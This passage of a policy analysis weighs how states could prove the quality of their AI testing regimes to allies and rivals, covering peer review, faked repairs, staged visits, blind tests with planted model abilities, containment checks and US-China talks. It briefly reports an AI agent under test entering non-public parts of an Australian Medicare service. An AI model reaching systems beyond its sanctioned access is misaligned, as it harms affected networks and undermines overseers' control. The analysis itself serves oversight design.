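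Refusals that cluster around one subject are suspicious. If a state turns down 2 of 50 requests about test methods but 9 of 12 about containment, reviewers should suspect that its containment is weak, even though containment files do hold some real secrets.

An arbiter with a security clearance could read documents that the reviewers cannot. The state and the secretariat would agree on this person before the visit, and the arbiter would have two days to decide whether a document was actually sensitive and whether a summary would be enough. In *Reynolds*, an arbiter would have had to read only one accident report. The state grants the clearance, which gives it some control over who can serve, so it should clear three candidates and let the secretariat pick one for each dispute.

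The report should also include a public count of requests and refusals for each criterion, and of how many refusals the arbiter found unjustified. The count takes almost no effort to produce and reveals no secrets. Reviewers could inflate it by asking for things they don't need, and a state could lower it by informally persuading them not to ask. To limit both problems, reviewers should put every request in writing and explain which finding depends on it.

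Finally, a requirement that a government has not shown it meets should count as unmet, as in FATF reviews, so that the government gains nothing by withholding evidence. The published verdict would still be "not demonstrated", but another state deciding whether to recognise the regime's results would treat it as a failure.

A rule that fails every regime that refuses to show its containment records would hurt some sound regimes. Suppose 100 sound and 100 weak regimes undergo review, and 20 of the sound ones and 50 of the weak ones refuse. A regime that refuses then has only a 29% chance of being sound, which justifies caution, but the rule would still fail 20 sound regimes. It would be hardest on states that test models inside their intelligence agencies. According to KEYT, some American officials want to route testing through the National Security Agency, while others warn that its secrecy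 rules would complicate the work. Those secrecy rules would also complicate peer evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining the levels of secrecy before the first classified finding, because national-security labels tend to spread when nobody has defined them.

### Raising the stakes

Publishing verdicts and penalizing bad ones makes a good verdict more valuable to a government. The government can get one by repairing its regime or by faking an improvement, and its choice depends on how likely reviewers are to detect a fake.

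Suppose a repair costs £10 million and a convincing fake costs £1 million. If reviewers catch the fake, the government loses the reward for a good verdict and suffers embarrassment worth £4 million. A government that cares only about these sums would behave as follows:

| Chance that reviewers catch a fake | Reward worth £5 million | Reward worth £8 million | Reward worth £20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
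| 10% | Fakes | Fakes | Fakes |
| 50% | Does nothing | Fakes | Repairs |
| 80% | Does nothing | Does nothing | Repairs |

For example, if the reward is £8 million and the chance of detection is 50%, faking brings in £4 million on average and costs £1 million plus an average of £2 million in embarrassment. Faking therefore gains £1 million on average, whereas a repair would lose £2 million.

Higher stakes lead governments to fix problems only when reviewers are good at catching faked improvements. If reviewers catch one fake in ten, a bigger reward makes faking more attractive, as it may have done for governments that cared about their *Doing Business* rank. Strict reviewers also achieve little if they have no reward to offer, because the government has little reason to act. This is another reason for a new AI scheme to improve its checks before it adds penalties.

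Compared with published reviews, confidential ones let officials be more candid but put less pressure on them to fix problems. An official who knows that a report will stay private can admit that nobody watches the test environment at night, but can also leave it unwatched for another two years because no ally or journalist will ask about it. Nuclear security reviews are confidential despite this risk.

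A scheme could get some of both benefits by applying the 90-day delay before details become public only to faults that the state disclosed in its self-assessment. If the reviewers found a serious fault that officials had known about and left out, they would publish the failure immediately, without details that would help an attacker. States might respond by disclosing dozens of trivial faults to protect themselves, so the self-assessment should rank faults by seriousness. The delay should also not apply to warnings that other countries need. For example, if an evaluator's agents can reach the internet, governments whose networks are at risk should hear about it the same day.

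## Choosing a way to demonstrate quality to allies and to rivals

A government that wants other states to trust its testing has to decide how much to show and to whom. In an invented state, Ruritania, the national evaluator has 40 staff and tests three frontier models a year. Each model goes through four evaluations, on hacking, biology, safeguards and agent behaviour, so the evaluator produces twelve files a year. It classifies the six on hacking and biology. Developers provide their models voluntarily, as they do in Britain.

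Ruritania's allies would like to use its results. A rival suspects that the hacking tests are a cover for building cyberweapons. The staffing figures below are guesses, meant only to show proportions.

| | Acting alone | With allies | With the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Months 1–6 | Months 4–24 | Months 12–36 |
| Evaluator's work | 12 person-months | 24 person-months | 15 person-months |
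| Main steps | Publish methods and a record of decisions; make commitments; invite observers | Full peer review; joint tests; mutual recognition | Harmless tests; an attested run; a short visit; incident notices |
| What the others receive | Protocols, error rates, three-year totals | Also files drawn at random, with two cleared reviewers reading the classified ones | Scores on harmless tests, yes-or-no answers, warnings |
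| What Ruritania keeps back | All dangerous questions and classified results | Model weights, raw intelligence | Everything about unreleased models, and its best elicitation methods |

### What Ruritania can do alone

Two people could prepare the first publication in six months, because a competent evaluator already has its protocols, its margins of error and the error rates of its automated graders on file. The record of decisions is harder to publish because, with only three models a year, annual totals could identify a developer. Ruritania should therefore publish totals for three years at a time, showing how many of the nine models reached the evaluator before release, how many had a serious fault, and how often ministers acted.

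Nine models are too few to prove much. Even if nobody ever finds a dangerous ability that the evaluator missed in any of them, the true rate of such misses could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Ruritania would need decades of good results to show by its record alone that it rarely makes mistakes, and by then it would be testing quite different systems.

Commitments made in advance are more persuasive. In January, Ruritania could promise to name any frontier model sold in the country that it did not receive at least 14 days before release. It could also promise that if outsiders find a dangerous ability it tested for and missed, it will admit the miss within 30 days. A weak evaluator can make the same promises, but it will probably have to break one or embarrass itself. Outsiders can check both promises without seeing classified material. They can't yet check a promise to warn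 ministers within five days of a bad result, though dated fingerprints of the warnings would let reviewers check it later.

The evaluator would lose goodwill by doing this, because developers won't like seeing their names on a list of missing models. One of them might stop cooperating altogether. Ruritania should tell them about the list before it signs the next access agreements.

Inviting foreign observers takes little effort but shows less about the quality of Ruritania's reviews. Ruritania chooses the day and the test, so the observers see its staff at their best. At least one observer should come from a country that is not a close ally, since its praise would be more convincing.

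### What allies can add

Ruritania asks for a full peer review in month 4, and the team arrives in month 10. There are only twelve files a year, so the reviewers can read half of them. If two of the twelve are defective, a random draw of six includes at least one of them 77% of the time. If Ruritania could exclude its six classified files and both defective ones were among them, the reviewers would find neither.

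The two cleared reviewers therefore need access to the classified files. Some of these may contain another country's intelligence, which Ruritania has no right to share. Ruritania should keep such material in a separate annex from the day it arrives, so that it can remove the annex and still show the reviewers the rest of the file.

Joint tests follow in months 12 to 15, starting with hacking, the subject that harmless tasks represent best. Allies could recognise Ruritania's hacking results by month 24 and its biology results at least a year later.

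Recognition could save enough work to make up for the effort. Suppose Ruritania and four allies each spend 10 person-months a year testing each of the same three models, for a total of 150. If one evaluator tests each model and a second repeats the test, the total falls to 60. Each country then saves 18 person-months a year, so Ruritania takes about 16 months to recover the 24 person-months it spent.

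They would lose some protection by using two evaluators instead of five, though. If each evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a given danger and their mistakes are independent, five would all miss it about once in 3,000 times, while two would both miss it once in 25. The real difference is smaller because evaluators with similar methods tend to miss the same things, but it is still a good reason to keep the second test and to give it to the ally whose methods differ most.

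Allied recognition might also become more formal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the network of national institutes develop into an international agency that monitors domestic regimes. States without a certified regime could not import the most advanced AI chips. Access to chips is a stronger incentive than reputation, but the plan assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for it. The plan would also give little incentive to a rival whose chip supply the United States already restricts for strategic reasons, unless the United States was willing to lift those restrictions in return for a good review.

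### Biological weapons and the states that stay away

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Ten years later France suggested that members review one another voluntarily. It held a pilot in Paris in December 2013, with experts from nine other countries, including China, India and the United States. French officials explained how they control work on dangerous microbes, and the visitors asked questions.

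Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands then reviewed one another in 2015, Germany opened a military microbiology institute in Munich to foreign experts in 2016, and Morocco hosted a review in 2017. These exercises showed that rival states will meet in person to discuss each other's safeguards. But the reviews had no agreed standard that a state could fail to meet. Some members also objected that voluntary reviews might replace binding verification.

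In the hardest case, Russia had accused the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, of secret weapons work. In November 2018, 22 foreign experts from 17 countries visited the laboratory at Georgia's invitation and found no sign of anything but peaceful research. Russia declined its invitation and kept making the accusation. The visit may well have reassured undecided governments, but Russia, which had the most serious doubts, never saw the evidence.

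Rivals have occasionally visited each other's facilities. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Soviet institutes that were secretly developing biological weapons. Their hosts had prepared for months, yet the visitors noticed equipment, such as a chamber for explosive tests, that made no sense for vaccine research. In December a Soviet team that included Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, toured American sites. Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he saw no sign of an American weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report claiming there was one.

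Experts who know what to look for can see through a staged visit. An honest host cannot make the visitors' government report what they saw, so Ruritania should require any visiting team to sign a short factual record before it leaves. The visitors' government could still disown the record, but only by contradicting its own experts. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits in 1992, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, with Western experts still unable to enter Russia's military laboratories.

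### Managed access at chemical sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can ask the treaty's inspectors to search any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Governments would not have accepted this without protection for unrelated secrets, so the treaty lets the host manage the inspectors' access. Britain had tested the idea from the late 1980s with practice inspections at its own military sites.

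| What the host of a chemical inspection may do | What Ruritania could do for visitors from its rival |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover equipment | Clear desks and cover screens that show real tests |
| Limit sample analysis to banned chemicals and their traces | Answer agreed questions with yes or no |
| Let inspectors enter only some buildings, which they choose at random | Let visitors choose which test machine to examine |
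| In exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to an area | Admit one visitor to the control room |

If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it also has a duty to make every reasonable effort to show them by other means that the room contains nothing illegal. In most of the reviews described earlier, by contrast, a refusal leaves a gap in the evidence. Ruritania should accept the same duty. If it won't open a log, for example, it could let the visitors question the person who keeps it.

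A country facing a chemical weapons inspection may have up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country before it must let them into the site, but traces of a nerve agent can survive a thorough cleaning. Evidence from an AI review is easier to destroy because staff could rewrite a computer log in minutes, so Ruritania would have to publish fingerprints of its logs as it created them.

In the Convention's first 25 years, no member asked for one of these inspections. Governments apparently feared the political damage from a mistaken accusation, or expected the other side to retaliate. An unused right to demand visits may still deter cheating, but it produces no evidence. Ruritania and its rival should therefore schedule one visit each way, with no accusation required.

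### What the United States and China discussed in autumn 2026

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far only held talks. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that in May they planned a protocol of best practices to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it.

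Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Both governments announced the agreement, China through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither explained which incidents would justify a message. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement. She compares them to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that made each side a little less opaque to the other.

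In November Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list that subject. Pre-release checks are the closest the agenda comes to peer evaluation, since each government could describe how it tests a model without showing the other the results.

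The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said in an interview that both presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention that agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

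Neither government has offered to let the other judge its testing, and they publicly dispute what they agreed to in private. A rival of Ruritania would probably be no more open.

### What researchers think rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of rivals cooperating on AI safety. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides build. They consider research on verification and work on shared protocols relatively suitable. Evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear abilities are riskier because they involve information about national security.

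Two historical examples are encouraging because the countries involved kept most of their secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site to find out whether their instruments could verify compliance with a treaty. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply an aircraft of its own.

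Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that the United States and China might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warned that distrust could hinder even that.

### What Ruritania could offer its rival

An offer to a rival is worth making only if the rival can check it without trusting Ruritania and neither side would gain much by cheating. Harmless tests meet both conditions. From month 12, a neutral organiser could send both sides the same models, altered to contain planted abilities, and publish how many of these abilities each side found. The chemical weapons inspectorate has long tested laboratories in a similar way, using samples that contain undisclosed chemicals. Laboratories in the United States, China and Russia take part, and a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample.

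An attested run, in which a chip signs a statement of which program it ran, takes more work and provides less evidence. The rival won't trust a machine that Ruritania owns, so the computer would have to be in a third country where both sides could inspect it. They should use an open model and public questions, and each side should build the software itself from published code to guard against back doors. The first run would mainly test whether the method works between states that distrust each other.

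A two-day visit could take place in month 24. The rival cares more about containment than about the quality of Ruritania's biology questions, since an escaped agent might attack the rival's networks. The rival's four visitors could set up ten harmless servers at home before they leave. In Ruritania, they would pick a test machine and ask the staff to run a public model on it with instructions to contact those servers. If no server received a message, the containment worked that day.

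Ruritania could cheat by unplugging the machine for the afternoon, so the visitors should first watch it perform a routine task, such as fetching an update from an approved address. They would still learn nothing about the other 363 days of the year.

Incident notices would fill some of that gap. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the usual model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987 and still staff around the clock. The centers' short, formatted messages work because each government reports its own actions. With AI, companies have the information, and governments learned of some recent breaches only when companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless states also regulate the companies.

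Ruritania could partly solve this by requiring developers, in its access agreements, to report an incident to the evaluator within 24 hours. It should also decide beforehand which incidents require a notice to the other country. A simple rule would be to send one whenever an agent under test takes an unsanctioned action that reaches a computer there. If the United States and Australia had followed this rule in June, Washington would have had to notify Canberra that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, an incident EconoTimes also reports.

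The notice would give the time, the network addresses, whether the agent was still running, and whom to call. It would not name the model or quote the prompt. Staffing one desk day and night takes at least five people, so Ruritania should use its existing cyber emergency centre.

The rival can also check these notices against its own network records. If it finds ten intrusions from Ruritania's test addresses in a year but received only nine notices, it has some reason to doubt Ruritania's candour. It might also learn which of its defences Ruritania's agents got through, but it would have known that anyway.

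### How much two passes are worth together

Suppose Ruritania passes both a visit and a blind test. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 90% of sound regimes pass each check, while 60% of weak ones pass the visit and 20% pass the test. Passing both multiplies the odds that Ruritania's regime is sound by 1.5 × 4.5, or 6.75, so a government that had put the probability at 50% would raise it to 87%.

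That multiplication is valid only if the two checks fail independently. Ruritania might reserve one excellent team for foreign visitors. That team would impress the visitors and find the planted abilities, while less skilled colleagues tested the real models. Both checks would then miss the same weakness.

The table starts with 100 sound regimes and 100 weak ones. Of the sound regimes, 81 pass both checks. Of the weak ones, 60 pass the visit, and the result depends on how many of those 60 also pass the test.

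| Weak regimes that pass the test after passing the visit | Weak regimes that pass both | Belief after two passes, starting from 50% | Belief after two passes, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent checks) | 12 | 87% | 63% |
| 33% | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 36 | 69% | 36% |
| 90% | 54 | 60% | 27% |

In the 33% row, every weak regime that can pass the test can also pass the visit, but the visit still fails a tenth of the sound regimes. Passing both is therefore slightly weaker evidence of soundness than passing the test alone, which would raise an undecided government's confidence to 82%. In the last two rows, the flaw also undermines the test, and more than 20 weak regimes pass it. In the bottom row, a suspicious rival learns no more than it would from the visit alone.

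The organiser can make a show team less useful by giving the blind test to people drawn by lot from everyone who worked on the last three frontier models. Different bodies should run the visit and the test, so that one leak can't compromise both.

A second, independent blind test would raise the suspicious rival's confidence from 63% to 88% and take about 4 person-months. Another visit would take nearly as much work but raise it only to 72%. A blind test measures only skill, so governments that also want to know whether the tests are contained, or whether ministers act on them, still need the visit and the files.

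### Three objections

*Reviews may leak technique.* Ruritania can keep its elicitation prompts in the restricted tier and show its rival none of them, but it can't make a reviewer forget a clever method. It could hold its two newest methods back from shared tests and accept a lower score. Even harmless tests spread some knowledge, since a better way of bringing out a model's abilities also works for a developer in a rival country. Ruritania has to accept this loss, which is small for published methods and larger for those the evaluator invented.

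Reviews will lend approval to some weak regimes. Even with two independent checks, 12 of the 93 regimes that pass both are weak, and a government that stops testing because it trusts one of them is worse off than before. The second test of each model limits the damage. Recognition should also expire after two years and cover only the kinds of test that reviewers examined. Ruritania should forbid developers to advertise a model as safe on the basis of the country's review, although foreign newspapers will probably conclude that it is safe even if developers don't advertise it that way.

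*Reviews take scarce experts away from testing.* The whole programme takes 51 person-months of Ruritania's staff time, about a tenth of one year's total, and much of the work is done by the people best at finding dangerous abilities. If their absence delayed the test of a frontier model until after its release, the review would do more harm than good. Ruritania should therefore be able to postpone a visit once, by up to six weeks, if a developer confirms to the secretariat that a new model has arrived for testing.

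That doesn't help an evaluator with eight staff, because the allied programme alone would take up a quarter of its year's work. A state with an evaluator that small would do better to enter the harmless tests, publish its scores and rely on an ally's evaluator for frontier models. It would still need one or two people who can read the ally's reports critically and ask for the files behind them.
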